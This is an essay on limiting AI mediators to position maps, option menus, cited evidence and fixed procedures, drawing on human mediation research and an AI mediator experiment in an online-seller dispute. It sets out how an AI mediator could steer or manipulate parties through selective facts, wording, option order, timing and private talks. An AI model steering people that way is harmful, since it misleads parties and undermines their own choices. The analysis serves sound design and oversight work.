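# Restricting AI Mediators to Presenting Options and Evidence Rather Than Arguing

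## What mediators do and which channels of influence can be closed

A mediator helps the parties to a dispute reach an agreement but has no power to impose one, whereas a judge or arbitrator hears both sides and then decides. Divorcing couples, companies and states use mediators, and so, in a looser sense, do groups of citizens who want a common statement on a public question. But formal mediation is rare. Barendrecht (2026), in *Alternative Dispute Resolution*, cites surveys from 100 countries on how people's legal problems ended. Of the problems that were over, only 1.6% ended through mediation or arbitration, while about 34% ended in an agreement between the parties.

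An AI mediator is software, now usually a language model, that does some or all of a mediator's work in writing. It could bring mediation to many disputes that never get a human mediator. It could also use the same skills to push people toward an outcome that it or its operator prefers. Some designers therefore forbid the system to argue. It may describe the participants' positions, offer options, cite evidence or run a fixed procedure, but it must leave persuasion to the participants.

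### Where the value comes from

In *Psychological Impediments to Mediation Success*, Korobkin, a law professor and mediator, describes mediating a contract dispute that failed to settle although a deal seemed easy to reach. A supplier had $200,000 in unpaid bills, and the client said the supplier had not done all of the work. The supplier offered to settle for $160,000. The client could at best hope that a court would reduce the bill, but offered $25,000 and refused to go higher. Korobkin thought the client had fixed on an arbitrary figure and saw paying anything above it as a loss.

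Negotiation research offers several explanations for such failures. Barendrecht names five barriers: strong emotions, information that only one side has, hard bargaining, abuse of power, and different beliefs about what is fair. Mnookin (1993), in *Why Negotiations Fail*, adds that the interests of agents who bargain for others, such as lawyers, can differ from those of their clients. Most of what a mediator does is meant to address one of these barriers.

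The most obvious part of a mediator's job is carrying information. In a negligence case that Korobkin mediated, the plaintiff's lawyer put the chance of winning at 70%, while the defendant's lawyer put the chance of defeating the claim at 90%, and they could not both be right. Using those odds and invented sums, suppose that $100,000 is at stake and a trial costs each side $10,000. The plaintiff expects to clear $60,000 in court and will accept no less. The defendant expects a trial to cost $20,000 and will pay no more, so no settlement suits both. If a mediator persuades both that the odds are even, the plaintiff's minimum falls to $40,000, the defendant's maximum rises to $60,000, and any sum in between is better for both than going to court. Negotiation scholars call these limits reservation prices and the range between them the bargaining zone. Each side has good reason to hide its reservation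 price from the other, but may be willing to tell a mediator in confidence.

Private meetings with one side at a time, known as caucuses, also seem to reduce hostility. Welton, Pruitt and McGillicuddy, in *The Role of Caucusing in Community Mediation*, had coders record what people said in 51 hearings at a dispute centre in western New York. In caucuses, disputants showed less direct hostility than in joint sessions, gave more information and made more new proposals. Because these were observations of real hearings, they don't show how much of the difference the private setting caused.

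A mediator who knows what each side cares about can also look for joint gains, or improvements for both sides, usually by trading issues that they value differently. In the case of the unpaid bill, the client said that $25,000 was all he could afford. Korobkin suggested payment in instalments, which might have given the supplier more money and the client more time, but the suggestion didn't work. Someone also has to write an agreement that both sides can sign, which is slow work for two people who distrust each other's phrasing.

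People tend to think less of a proposal when it comes from their opponent, an effect psychologists call reactive devaluation. In a 1980s experiment that Korobkin reports, American students rated an arms control plan lower when told it came from Mikhail Gorbachev than when told it came from Ronald Reagan. A mediator can avoid this problem by proposing the terms, so that neither side has to go first. How much this helps depends on the parties' relationship. Korobkin and Chris Guthrie asked people to play the plaintiff in an injury case and varied who proposed the settlement. People were more likely to accept the mediator's proposal than the defendant's if the defendant had behaved badly throughout the lawsuit, but it made no difference who proposed it if the defendant had been polite.

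Together these make up mediation value, which is what a mediator adds compared with having none, in the form of more agreements, larger joint gains, less hostility, or statements that more people endorse. Its size is uncertain. Barendrecht finds the standard techniques plausible but says the evidence that they work is limited, because few of the thousands of evaluations are randomised trials with common measures.

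### Advocacy, steering and manipulation

Human mediators have long disagreed about how far they should go. Facilitative mediators manage the communication and leave the solution to the parties. In the dispute over the bill, a facilitative mediator would ask the client what lay behind the $25,000 and carry the answer to the supplier. Evaluative mediators also judge the merits or suggest terms. One of them might tell the client that a court would probably award about $180,000, and propose $150,000. Those who favour facilitation appeal to the parties' right to decide for themselves. Korobkin comes down on the evaluative side, for a practical reason: several of the cures for bias and reactive devaluation, such as vouching for an offer or proposing one, require the mediator to take a view of the substance. (The record of purely facilitative mediators is a separate matter.)

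Three further terms describe what can go wrong, and the same dispute can illustrate them.

Advocacy is arguing in free-form text for a particular conclusion or settlement. An AI mediator that writes the client four paragraphs on why $150,000 is the right figure is advocating, though it may be honest.

Steering means moving the outcome toward one the mediator or its operator favours, through any channel, openly or not. If the system offers the client a choice of $140,000, $150,000 or $160,000 and leaves out $110,000 because its operator prefers high settlements, it is steering without arguing.

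Manipulation is steering that works by misleading people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement. For example, a mediator would be manipulating the client if it falsely said that the supplier was about to walk out.

Advocacy and manipulation can each occur without the other, so whether a ban on arguing would remove much of the manipulation is an empirical question. The habits of human mediators give some reason for doubt. James Coben, himself a mediator, claims that mediators routinely manipulate and deceive to get settlements. His essay, reprinted in the EDNY ADR Department's ethics colloquium reader *Mediation Manipulation* (2019), describes colleagues who exaggerate progress early on to keep people talking, then play up the danger of stalemate when a deal is close. Others encourage the parties to skip lunch. One of the worst examples is a mediator who invents a demand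 by the other side in order to "drop" it at the right moment. Hardly any of these tactics involve arguing for a settlement, since they rely on timing, on how information is presented, and on the mediator being the only one who knows what went on in both rooms.

Mediators can often use the same techniques for good or bad ends. Korobkin notes that a warning about the cost of a trial tends to move people more than a promise of the same sum in savings, and recommends the warning when a party has fixed on an unrealistic number. A mediator who wanted a quick settlement regardless of its terms would use the same warning. Coben would count many of these techniques as manipulation whatever the motive, since the parties often don't know they are being used on them.

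To find a deal, an AI mediator has to understand what people want, what they fear and how they will react to particular wording. It would need the same understanding to manipulate them, which is the main reason for restricting AI mediators. Nobody can train a model to have one ability without the other, so the restrictions limit what the mediator may do with its understanding.

### Six channels and four restrictions

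An influence channel is any route by which a mediator can change what people believe or choose. A text-based AI has no say over the seating or the lunch break, but it has at least six channels:

- Free argument: it can make a case in its own words.
- Choice of facts: it can mention the court ruling that favours the supplier and pass over the one that favours the client.
- Wording: it can summarise a demand for $100,000 as a request for "substantial compensation", a human mediator's trick that Coben mentions.
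- Choice and order of options: it can decide which settlements anyone gets to consider, and which one comes first. Political scientists call this power agenda control.
- Timing: it can choose when to pass on an offer, when to call a vote and when to announce that time is running out.
- Private talks: it can tell each side something different, and neither can check.

Each of the four restrictions limits the system to one kind of output or conduct. A position map, which software computes from participants' own votes or statements, shows where they stand and where they agree and differ. An option menu, or slate, is a short list of possible settlements or statements from which participants choose. A cited-evidence rule requires the system to attach a source to every factual claim. A fixed procedure sets the steps, their order and the time for each in advance. For example, both sides might speak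 for ten minutes, then list their needs, then make an offer. The table covers each restriction separately, in a fairly strict form.

| Channel | Position map | Option menu | Cited evidence | Fixed procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free argument | Closed | Closed | Mostly closed | Open, unless a script also fixes the messages |
| Choice of facts | Closed, if the system adds no facts of its own | Closed, if options come without reasons | Open | Open, unless scripted |
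| Wording | Open in labels and summaries | Open | Closed for quotations, open for paraphrase | Open, unless scripted |
| Choice and order of options | No settlements on offer, but the order of statements stays open | Open | Closed, if the system proposes no terms | Order closed, choice open |
| Timing | Open | Open | Open | Closed |
| Private talks | Closed | Open, if the system interviews each side first | Open, unless everyone sees the same evidence | Closed, if the steps are joint or identical for both sides |

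No column in the table is closed in every row. The first three restrictions limit content but not timing, and a fixed procedure does roughly the reverse, so there is a case for combining them. A "closed" cell can also mean that someone else now makes the decision. If the system can't choose the order of the steps, the person who wrote the procedure has chosen it for every dispute the system will handle. That may well be an improvement, since others can inspect a written procedure before they agree to it, but the choice still isn't neutral.

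The two formats also have different drawbacks. A system that presents a menu of options can still make a proposal, so neither side has to go first. A system that only maps positions can't do this or search for trades, so people have to find any trades themselves.

### What designers hope to build

Some proposed systems would do much more than draft letters. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, described several in *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, a series of design proposals published in early 2026. The part on coordination, *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, begins with "fast facilitation", a system for groups of 3 to 300 people making a decision. The system reads the background documents and talks briefly and privately with each participant. It maps the considerations and disagreements, does its own research where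 relevant, and works out whose input is most likely to change this map. Then it circulates a summary, proposes consensus statements or next steps, and revises them until they have the broadest possible support. Forethought thinks this is fairly feasible with current technology and cites the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for a group to vote on, as an early version.

That design can influence people through private talks, the facts it selects in its research, the wording of its summary, the options it proposes, and its timing (whom to ask and when to stop revising). The only channel it can do without is free argument, so a rule that said only "do not argue" would barely change fast facilitation.

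A second sketch, "automated negotiation", gives each party an AI delegate that learns what its principal wants and bargains for it. The delegates talk through a neutral mediator system, which hears private information from all sides, must not leak it, and looks for deals that everyone will think well of. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and a deal might or might not be worth making, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can both make honesty the best strategy and secure every worthwhile trade. Forethought accepts that parties will therefore sometimes do better by misleading the mediator, and hopes for designs in which this seldom helps them. But a mediator that expects people to mislead it has to infer what they want from more than what they tell it, and the better it gets at that, the more it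 knows about them that it could use to steer them.

Forethought focuses mostly on dangers from users, such as companies fixing prices, criminals organising, or a small group plotting a coup. It pays less attention to the danger of a biased mediator. It does say that the full version of a related tool for AI arbitration would need a degree of verifiable neutrality that nobody can achieve today. A mediator that hears everyone's secrets and writes the proposals seems to need such neutrality nearly as much.

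Lawyers have also met this problem in practice. In February 2026, UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, held a meeting in New York on AI and dispute resolution. The programme of its *Colloquium on the use of artificial intelligence in dispute resolution* (2026) assigned one panel to examine how mediators can use AI to support human judgment without replacing it. *AI and Mediation*, McLaughlin's slides for a talk to that panel, describes MAIA, a tool at a mediation centre in Singapore. MAIA prepares chronologies, tables of common and divergent positions, and first drafts of settlement agreements for the parties' lawyers to revise, but it takes no part in the sessions. McLaughlin's list of options for regulators includes setting one standard for case preparation and another for live use.

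McLaughlin then asked the panel whether an AI is preparing or intervening when it generates a settlement structure that the human mediator presents to the parties without important changes. The case makes the boundary look less firm. The AI finishes before the parties meet, so the timing makes it preparation, but the parties then discuss terms that the AI chose, in its wording, with a trusted person's authority behind them. In the table above, the channel for options stays open unless the mediator would have changed or refused a bad draft.

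Sorting systems by when they act, or by whether a person passes on their output, therefore does not tell us much. It is more useful to ask how much of the value of mediation survives a particular restriction, and how much steering the mediator or its operator can still do through the remaining channels.

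## Human mediators who only facilitate, compared with those who propose or press

Human mediators worked under rules against pushing the parties long before such rules were considered for AI. Many court programmes tell mediators to leave the terms to the parties, but diplomats who mediate between states often offer money or threaten sanctions. Four decades of studies have compared mediators across this range. They give some idea of what is lost when mediators hold back, though few can separate the effect of the mediator's style from the effect of the kind of dispute.

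### Leverage in international crises

Research on crises between states distinguishes three styles of mediation. Facilitators carry messages and keep the two sides talking, and formulators also draft proposals. In the third style, the mediator uses leverage, rewarding the parties for signing or punishing them for refusing. When Jimmy Carter mediated between Egypt and Israel in the late 1970s, for instance, American aid to both countries helped secure the treaty. Scholars call this third style manipulation, though it need not involve misleading anyone.

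Beardsley, Quinn and colleagues (2006), in *Mediation style and crisis outcomes*, compared the three styles using data on international crises from 1918 to 2001. Leverage had the strongest effect on whether the parties reached a formal agreement and whether the mediation helped to end the crisis, while facilitation did most to reduce tension lastingly. Formulation, the style closest to an AI that proposes terms, was not the most effective style for any of these outcomes.

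The idea of a bargaining zone suggests why. A facilitator can help two governments find a zone that already exists, mainly by correcting what each believes about the other. If there is no zone, better information won't produce a deal, but aid worth more than the gap between the two sides' limits can. Such a deal may last only as long as the aid does, whereas an agreement that both sides preferred without any inducement depends less on the mediator staying involved. Facilitated agreements may also last longer because facilitators get agreements only in crises that were fairly easy to settle.

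Other research has similar findings on leverage but less clear ones on facilitation. In *Mediating International Crises*, Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues (2003) combined historical data with experiments on people, and concluded that mediators who used leverage were more likely to manage a crisis well than those who only facilitated. In a literature summary, Sweden's Expert Group for Aid Studies (EBA, 2017) credits coercive mediation with faster but sometimes less durable agreements, and facilitation with more durable agreements and more satisfied parties. EBA counts Wilkenfeld's study as evidence for facilitation, which seems generous, since Wilkenfeld and colleagues found that mediation in general made the parties more satisfied, and favoured leverage when they compared styles.

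### What went with settlement in ordinary disputes

*Report of the Task Force on Research on Mediator Techniques* (Wissler, 2017), from an American Bar Association task force, is the fullest review for disputes among ordinary people and companies. It covers 47 studies, mostly of court cases, divorces, labour disputes and quarrels between neighbours, and sorts what mediators did into categories. The table shows how many studies found each kind of effect. A study with mixed results is counted more than once in the same row.

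| What the mediator did | Settlement: less likely / no effect / more likely | Disputants' views and relationships: worse / no effect / better |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed or directed the parties | 5 / 14 / 11 | 6 / 6 / 1 |
| Recommended a particular settlement | 0 / 4 / 4 | 2 / 3 / 1 |
| Suggested possible options | 1 / 5 / 7 | 3 / 6 / 4 |
| Evaluated the case or gave opinions | 1 / 12 / 8 | 3 / 3 / 2 |
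| Asked the parties for solutions | 0 / 2 / 4 | 0 / 3 / 2 |
| Structured the agenda | 1 / 4 / 7 | 1 / 1 / 2 |
| Summarised, reframed or used a non-directive style | 5 / 5 / 5 | 1 / 4 / 5 |

These counts are crude because they give a weak study the same weight as a strong one, and few of the studies reported how large their effects were. Still, pressing raised settlement in more studies than it lowered it, though it tended to worsen disputants' views of the mediator or of each other. Proposals and evaluations seldom reduced settlement, and disputants' reactions to them varied widely.

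The last three rows describe work that a facilitative mediator could do, with different results. No study found a negative effect from asking the parties for solutions, though only a handful examined it. Structuring the agenda also had good results, which is mildly encouraging for AI mediators that follow a fixed procedure. Summarising, reframing and holding back lowered settlement as often as they raised it. A mediator who refrains from arguing therefore still needs to take an active role, such as by asking for solutions or structuring the agenda.

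In an earlier study of general civil cases by Wissler, settlement was more likely when the mediator recommended particular terms, but disputants felt more pressure and thought the process less fair. When mediators suggested several possible options, settlement was no more likely than when they didn't, and disputants again felt more pressure, but they didn't think the process less fair. Across all the studies, though, suggesting options did about as well as recommending terms.

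The closest human counterpart to an AI that may not argue is the "neutral" mediator in two overlapping studies by James Wall and colleagues, also of civil cases. Neutral mediators took no sides, gave no evaluation and did not try to change anyone's position. "Evaluative" mediators analysed both sides' strengths and weaknesses and made suggestions, and "pressing" mediators pushed hard for concessions. The evaluative mediators settled the most cases and the neutral ones the fewest. But in the study that measured satisfaction, disputants were happiest with the neutral mediators and least happy with the pressing ones.

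Wall and colleagues also recorded whether mediators announced their style at the start. Both the evaluative and the pressing mediators settled most cases when they told the disputants their approach and then followed it. So these mediators did not need to hide their steering for it to work. A rule that requires an AI to disclose its attempts to influence people might prevent fewer settlements than a rule that forbids those attempts.

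### Watching mediators at work in Maryland

For *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (2016), a study for the Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts, observers sat in on 116 minor civil cases, such as small claims and landlord-tenant disputes. They classified what the mediators said and did under sixteen codes, instead of relying, as researchers often do, on mediators' own accounts. The study then used factor analysis, a statistical technique, to group behaviours that tended to occur together. Participants filled in questionnaires before and after the session and took a phone survey some months later. After a year, researchers checked the court records.

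The mediators' behaviours fell into three groups. "Eliciting" meant asking participants for solutions, summarising their ideas and checking how those ideas would work. "Reflecting" meant restating people's feelings and interests. "Offering" meant giving opinions and promoting the mediator's own solutions.

The parties reached agreement in 57 of the 116 cases. Eliciting was the only one of the three groups associated with agreement. It was also associated with participants saying they had understood each other, and with fewer returns to court over the next year to enforce the outcome. Offering made no measurable difference to agreement, but months later, people whose mediators had done more of it were less satisfied with the outcome and less likely to recommend the process. Reflecting helped in the short term, for example by making people feel more able to talk and make a difference, but had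 no detectable effect later.

In a companion study, researchers for the Maryland Judiciary observed 135 child-custody cases. Some mediators did more "directing", which included supporting one parent's ideas and telling the parents how to behave. According to Wissler, directing was unrelated to settlement, but parents whose mediators directed more filed more adversarial motions afterwards.

Taken together, the Maryland results favour restraint, but one reason to discount them is that the link between eliciting and agreement may be partly circular. Observers counted a mediator as summarising solutions when the mediator summarised an agreement the parties had made or handed them a written one, which can happen only if the parties have agreed on something. The lower rate of return to court is harder to explain this way, because that analysis controlled for whether the case had settled.

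The other reason is that these mediators hardly ever pressed the parties. Promoting their own solutions made up about 6% of their coded behaviour, and supporting or criticising one side made up less than half a percent. The study therefore compares restrained mediators with slightly less restrained ones, and can't show what a determined advocate would have achieved. The long-term results are also limited, because researchers reached only 42% of participants for the phone survey.

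The observers also recorded how much of each session the mediator spent in caucus, talking privately with one side. More time in caucus made no difference to agreement, but it was associated with people feeling that the mediator had pressured them and controlled the outcome, and with more returns to court. This seems at odds with the calmer caucuses that Welton and colleagues observed in New York, but both findings could be true if people behave better in private and later wonder what the mediator told the other side. In the task force's review, caucusing generally raised settlement only in labour disputes. In small cases, at least, requiring an AI to say the same thing to both sides may do little harm.

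### The argument over evaluation

Mediators have argued about evaluation mostly on grounds of principle. In *Understanding Mediators' Orientations, Strategies, and Techniques* (1996), the law professor Leonard Riskin classified mediators along two axes, from facilitative to evaluative and from a narrow definition of the problem to a broad one. In the dispute over the supplier's unpaid bill, an evaluative-narrow mediator would predict what a court would award, while a facilitative-narrow one would ask each side what it expected from a court. Broad mediators would take up the future of the business relationship, with the evaluative one proposing a new contract and the facilitative one asking the parties what they would want in a new contract.

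Riskin meant to describe what mediators did and help people choose among them, but critics objected that half of what he described wasn't mediation. Lela Love, another law professor, published *The Top Ten Reasons Why Mediators Should Not Evaluate* in 1997. By evaluating, Love meant giving advice, predicting the court's decision, proposing a fair settlement or pressing the parties to accept one. Love argued that people who expect a verdict treat the mediator as a judge, so they hide their weak points and argue their case instead of talking to each other. Love also argued that an evaluation can stop a negotiation, because the side it favours becomes less willing to compromise, and that parties have no protection against a mediator's mistakes like the rules of evidence and appeals they have in court. Love accepted processes that mixed mediation with evaluation, as long as nobody called them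 mediation.

Defenders of evaluation reply that many parties, especially those with lawyers, hire a mediator to hear an informed outsider's view. Korobkin's point that only a mediator who takes a position can overcome some biases supports them. The line between facilitating and evaluating is also hard to draw in practice. A facilitative mediator may ask, "What will you do if the judge doesn't believe your witness?", but the party will probably hear an opinion about the witness. Riskin later replaced the terms "facilitative" and "evaluative" with "elicitive" and "directive" in *Decisionmaking in Mediation* (2003). A question can be directive if the mediator asks it to sway someone. A ban on statements of opinion would therefore still let an AI mediator do a good deal of arguing through questions.

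The task force's counts don't support the fear that evaluation often stops negotiations, since only one study found that it reduced settlement, and only in one of several courts. The counts aren't evidence for or against Love's worry about mistakes, because they include settlements based on wrong predictions. That worry is more serious with AI, because a mediator who overestimates what injury claims are worth misleads the parties to a few dozen cases a year, while a widely used model with the same bias would affect all of its cases in the same direction.

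### Steering as part of the job

Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues interviewed 21 professional mediators for *MedAIting with the Mediators* (2026), 16 in the United States and five in the United Arab Emirates, with an average of nearly 14 years' experience. One of the three main difficulties identified in the interviews was having to steer without formal authority, through persuasion, trust-building and communication.

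Most of this steering concerned the process. Mediators persuaded reluctant people to take part, explained what would happen, agreed an agenda and kept their own tempers. A mediator can do all of this without favouring a particular outcome.

But some mediators steered outcomes. Those who handled business disputes and small claims were often more directive, and six of the 21 made recommendations. Stephen described a divorce in which the husband "wanted the wife on the street", and said he worked on the husband until they reached a fair agreement. Noah, who mediates business disputes, gives less weight to lawyers who have come to posture and concentrates on the executives who can make a deal. Sophie, a divorce mediator, thought pushing for an agreement was overstepping, however.

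Barring a mediator from arguing would remove something essential if the bar covered the process as well as the terms. Wissler's review gives some support to the mediators' emphasis on trust. It found that private meetings before the mediation raised settlement when mediators used them to build trust, but had no effect or a negative one when mediators used them to sell a proposal. An AI barred from arguing for terms could still build trust if it may explain the process, listen and encourage people to continue, but not if it can only display a map of positions.

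Stephen's intervention is harder to replace. An AI under a cited-evidence rule could show the husband what courts usually award, and that might be enough. If the husband ignored it and the wife was too frightened to object, the AI would have to let the unfair agreement go ahead or stop the mediation. The AI also couldn't use Noah's tactic. Garcia Ayala and colleagues sketched an agent that charts the parties' positions on a screen, and noticed that it would plot a lawyer's bad-faith demand as a real constraint, making the two sides look further apart than they are. The human mediator would then have to accept a misleading chart or visibly take sides by leaving the demand out.

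Sophie was restrained herself, but she hoped an AI would be more evaluative. She said people overestimate their chances in court, and an AI could tell them the odds when she could not. But Lina had seen a negotiation stall after an AI suggested a settlement figure and the parties fixed on it. Neither account is strong evidence, though Lina's at least describes something that happened.

### How far the human record applies to AI

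Mediators choose their style to fit the case, and this distorts almost every comparison above. In the community disputes that Jo Zubek and colleagues studied, more pressure went with fewer settlements. The researchers attributed both to stubborn disputants, who made the mediator press harder and also refused to settle. The bias can also make proposals look more effective than they are. One mediator of employment cases proposed terms in 90% of them, and the cases with proposals settled more often. But this mediator made no proposal when the parties seemed able to settle on their own or when they were very far apart, and the second group would probably have failed anyway.

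The studies also disagree on which style suits which case. Rodney Lim and Peter Carnevale found that suggesting terms was associated with more settlement when the parties were hostile and less when they weren't. Jean Hiltrop found roughly the reverse in labour disputes. These findings offer no clear rule for an AI designer who wants to allow proposals only where they help.

Simulations avoid some of these problems. In one from 1975, Jean Bartunek and colleagues had mediators in a mock labour dispute suggest a compromise, teach the two sides to paraphrase each other, or call a short break. Settlement rates did not differ overall, but when negotiators had to answer to the people they represented, the suggestion and the paraphrasing lesson both produced more agreements than the break. In Wall's 1984 simulation of a sales negotiation, joint outcomes were higher when the mediator proposed a point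 of agreement, though the negotiators got nothing if they failed to agree within about an hour. Two old experiments with little at stake are weak evidence, but in the first, teaching paraphrasing without proposing any terms worked as well as suggesting a compromise.

"Pressing" in this literature also often includes power that an AI mediator would not have. States offer aid. Judges who run settlement conferences can threaten and penalise lawyers. In nearly half of the cases that Zubek's group studied, the mediator would decide the dispute if the talks failed. The success of leverage in international crises is therefore little evidence of what an AI would lose by giving up argument, because argument alone doesn't change what happens to a government that refuses to sign.

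The evidence on proposals and evaluations is the better guide, since both rely mostly on what the mediator knows. A ban on argument would still let the mediator propose options, and would mainly remove its opinion of the case. In the task force's count, such opinions more often had no effect on settlement than made it more likely, so losing them would matter in some disputes but probably not much on average.

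Nobody knows whether an AI's opinion would influence disputants as much as a retired judge's, or more, but software should make the question easier to study. Wissler notes that human mediators can hardly conduct a meaningful mediation if they must follow a fixed script regardless of what the disputants say. But a researcher can give the same model the same dispute many times and change only whether it may propose terms.

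## AI mediators that propose trade-offs in a dispute

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) put an AI mediator into live arguments between a customer and an online seller, and compared it with untrained human mediators and with no mediator. The AI could ask questions, calm people down, suggest terms and argue. It differed from the humans most clearly in how often it proposed trades, which a mediator can do without arguing for anything. The experiment therefore gives some idea of what a mediator limited to presenting options might achieve, although it didn't test one.

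### The dispute over the jersey

Hale, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) designed the scenario with an expert in dispute resolution to make people angry, as part of *KODIS*, an earlier collection of role-played arguments. A buyer orders a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller thinks the buyer misread the listing and refuses a refund. Each has posted a bad review of the other. The two sides read different versions of what happened, so each can sincerely think the other is lying.

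The buyer and seller have four issues to settle: the refund (none, partial or full), whether the buyer takes down the review of the seller, whether the seller takes down the review of the buyer, and who apologises. Before the talks, each side divides 100 points among the issues according to how much it cares about them. Its final score is U = w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + w₃ℓ₃ + w₄ℓ₄, where each w is the weight it gave an issue and each ℓ is how favourable the outcome on that issue is to it, from 0 to 1. A partial refund counts as 0.5 for both sides. Participants with higher scores get a larger cash bonus, and nobody gets a bonus if either side walks away.

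All 164 human disputants played the seller, while the language model GPT-4o played the buyer, using the average weights of human buyers in the earlier collection. Hale and Gratch chose an AI buyer because disputes in that collection typically broke down when a seller answered anger with anger, and many human buyers never showed anger.

Fifty-five sellers had an AI mediator, 50 had a human one and 59 had none. The human mediators were online workers, like the sellers, and earned more if the parties realised more of the possible joint gains. Both kinds of mediator could see how each side had divided its 100 points, and both had the same instructions to let the parties settle things themselves if possible and to step in for reasons such as insults, deadlock or unreasonable demands. After each message, a small model rated the need for the AI mediator to intervene from one to ten, and if the rating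 was above seven, a larger model, GPT-5, wrote a message. The prompt called for neutrality and a voluntary agreement.

### A trade worked through

The average weights show why both parties can gain in this dispute. Suppose an apology matters only to the person who receives it, as the scoring implies. The obvious compromise is a partial refund, with both reviews left up and no apologies. The alternative is a trade in which the seller gives a full refund, the buyer's review comes down, the seller's review stays up and both apologise.

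| Issue | Buyer's weight | Seller's weight | Split: buyer / seller | Trade: buyer / seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 57 | 38.9 | 28.5 / 19.45 | 57 / 0 |
| Buyer's review of the seller | 14 | 30.3 | 14 / 0 | 0 / 30.3 |
| Seller's review of the buyer | 16 | 15.7 | 0 / 15.7 | 0 / 15.7 |
| Apologies | 13 | 15.1 | 0 / 0 | 13 / 15.1 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 42.5 / 35.15 | 70 / 61.1 |

Both sides do much better if the seller gives a refund and the buyer removes their review, because each gives up something that the other values more. A seller who is arguing about whether the listing mentioned a particular player may never notice this.

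The two apologies supply more than half of the extra 53 points, and in real life many people would hate to apologise for something they don't think they did. But the trade doesn't depend on them. Without any apologies it still gives the buyer 57 and the seller 46, which beats splitting the difference for both. (If the seller's review came down too, the total would barely change but about 16 points would move from the seller to the buyer, so whoever picks the trade also influences who gets the gain.)

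Hale and Gratch measured how much room each dispute had for such trades by comparing the two sides' lists of weights. Their measure, integrative potential, is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists:

IP = 1 − (b · s) / (|b| |s|)

Here b is the buyer's list, s is the seller's, b · s is the sum of their products issue by issue, and |b| and |s| are the lengths of the two lists as vectors. The result is 0 if both sides divide their points in the same proportions. It is 1 if the two sides care about entirely different issues, for example if the buyer wants only a refund and the seller wants only the bad review removed.

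The measure comes to about 0.08 for the average weights in the table, because both sides care most about the refund. That seems low for a dispute in which a trade can add 53 points. The measure captures differences in priorities but misses issues where both sides can gain at once, such as the apologies. Individual sellers also differed a lot from the average. Some cared far more about the review than the money, and their disputes scored higher.

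### What the AI mediator changed

The AI did not clearly produce more agreements. One side walked away in 47.3% of disputes with an AI mediator, 58.0% with a human mediator and 54.2% with no mediator, differences that could easily be due to chance (p = .53). The groups were too small to show whether the AI helped. A rough calculation from the counts suggests that, compared with having no mediator, the AI could have cut walkaways by as much as 25 percentage points or raised them by as much as 11.

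Walkaways were also far more common than when two humans had the same dispute without a mediator. Only about 18% of disputes in the earlier collection ended in a walkaway, even though people there kept a small part of the bonus if they failed to agree. The AI buyer may have been harder to deal with than a person, so the results may not carry over to disputes between humans.

The evidence on emotion is better. A language model scored each of the seller's messages for emotions such as anger and compassion, and Hale and Gratch compared messages just before and after each intervention. With the AI mediator, negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. It didn't fall significantly with human mediators, or in unmediated disputes at the points where the AI would have stepped in. Positive emotion also rose after the AI's messages, but the three conditions did not differ significantly.

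"Negative emotion" here combines anger, fear and sadness. When human raters scored a sample of the same messages, they agreed moderately with the model about anger but hardly agreed about fear or sadness. For anger alone, the difference between conditions was not quite statistically significant (p = .07). So the AI probably calmed sellers down a little, at least for a message or two.

Hale and Gratch tested whether the AI's advantage over human mediators in joint gains grew as the room for trades increased. It seemed to, but the result for the two sides' combined points narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .056). The result was significant for the seller's points alone (p = .04) but not for the buyer's (p = .16).

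This analysis left out the disputes without a mediator, so it compares the AI only with novice mediators and doesn't show that the AI added joint gains over having no mediator. It also counted a walkaway as zero points for both sides, so an AI that got more people to agree would have raised the combined points even if the terms were no better than anyone else's.

The mediators differed most in what they wrote. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of the points where it could have spoken, compared with 7% for the human mediators. Message volume doesn't explain the gap, since the AI sent about seven messages per dispute and the humans about six. The AI named terms, while the humans tended to say that both sides would have to compromise without saying how.

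### Would a list of options be enough?

In one message, the AI offered the parties two packages. In the first, the buyer would post a short apology and the seller would take down or update the review and give a 20% store credit. In the second, the buyer would return the jersey at their own expense for a full refund, and both would post neutral updates. The message was already a menu of options, so a rule against advocacy would hardly have changed it. A mediator under such a rule therefore need not lose its ability to find trades.

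The store credit and the return postage were not on the parties' score sheets. The AI came up with them to help the parties reach agreement, as a good human mediator might. A system that could only recombine outcomes from a fixed list could not do this, although it would be easier to check.

It is harder to say what else the AI would lose, because its messages did several things at once. Using a standard set of categories for negotiation talk, Hale and Gratch found that the average AI message fitted about three categories and the average human message only one. Besides proposing trade-offs, the AI asked more questions, clarified more, proposed more next steps and showed more signs of active listening. Another of its messages restated what each side wanted before suggesting terms. A seller might calm down because the AI acknowledged the complaint, or because it offered a way out of the argument.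 The study's design can't separate these explanations, and it had no group in which the AI could only offer options.

Adding such a group would be fairly easy. The same model could send only numbered packages to some sellers, only questions and summaries to others, and unrestricted messages to the rest. If the packages alone produced most of the joint gains, the case for the restriction would be much stronger. The research on human mediators gives some reason to expect this, since disputes settled about as often when mediators suggested several options as when they recommended one.

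In older research that comes closer to a direct test, Chalamish and Kraus (2010) built AutoMed, a mediator that did little except propose settlements. Each party ranked the issues and the possible outcomes on each issue, without numerical weights. AutoMed used these rankings to estimate how each party would order every possible agreement. It discarded any agreement that both parties would rank below the same alternative, and made its suggestions from a combined list of the rest. In an experiment with 82 people, every pair with AutoMed reached an agreement, while some pairs without it ran out of time or gave up. The mediated pairs also finished faster and were more satisfied with the result.

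Options alone can help mediate a dispute, at least in a structured setting. AutoMed's users exchanged offers by picking items from drop-down lists, which leaves little room for insults. AutoMed also shows that a mediator can learn people's priorities without questioning them if they are willing to fill in a form. Hale and Gratch's mediators also received the parties' weights ready-made. In a real dispute, people may not know their own priorities or may misreport them to get a better deal, which would put a mediator that can't ask follow-up questions at a disadvantage.

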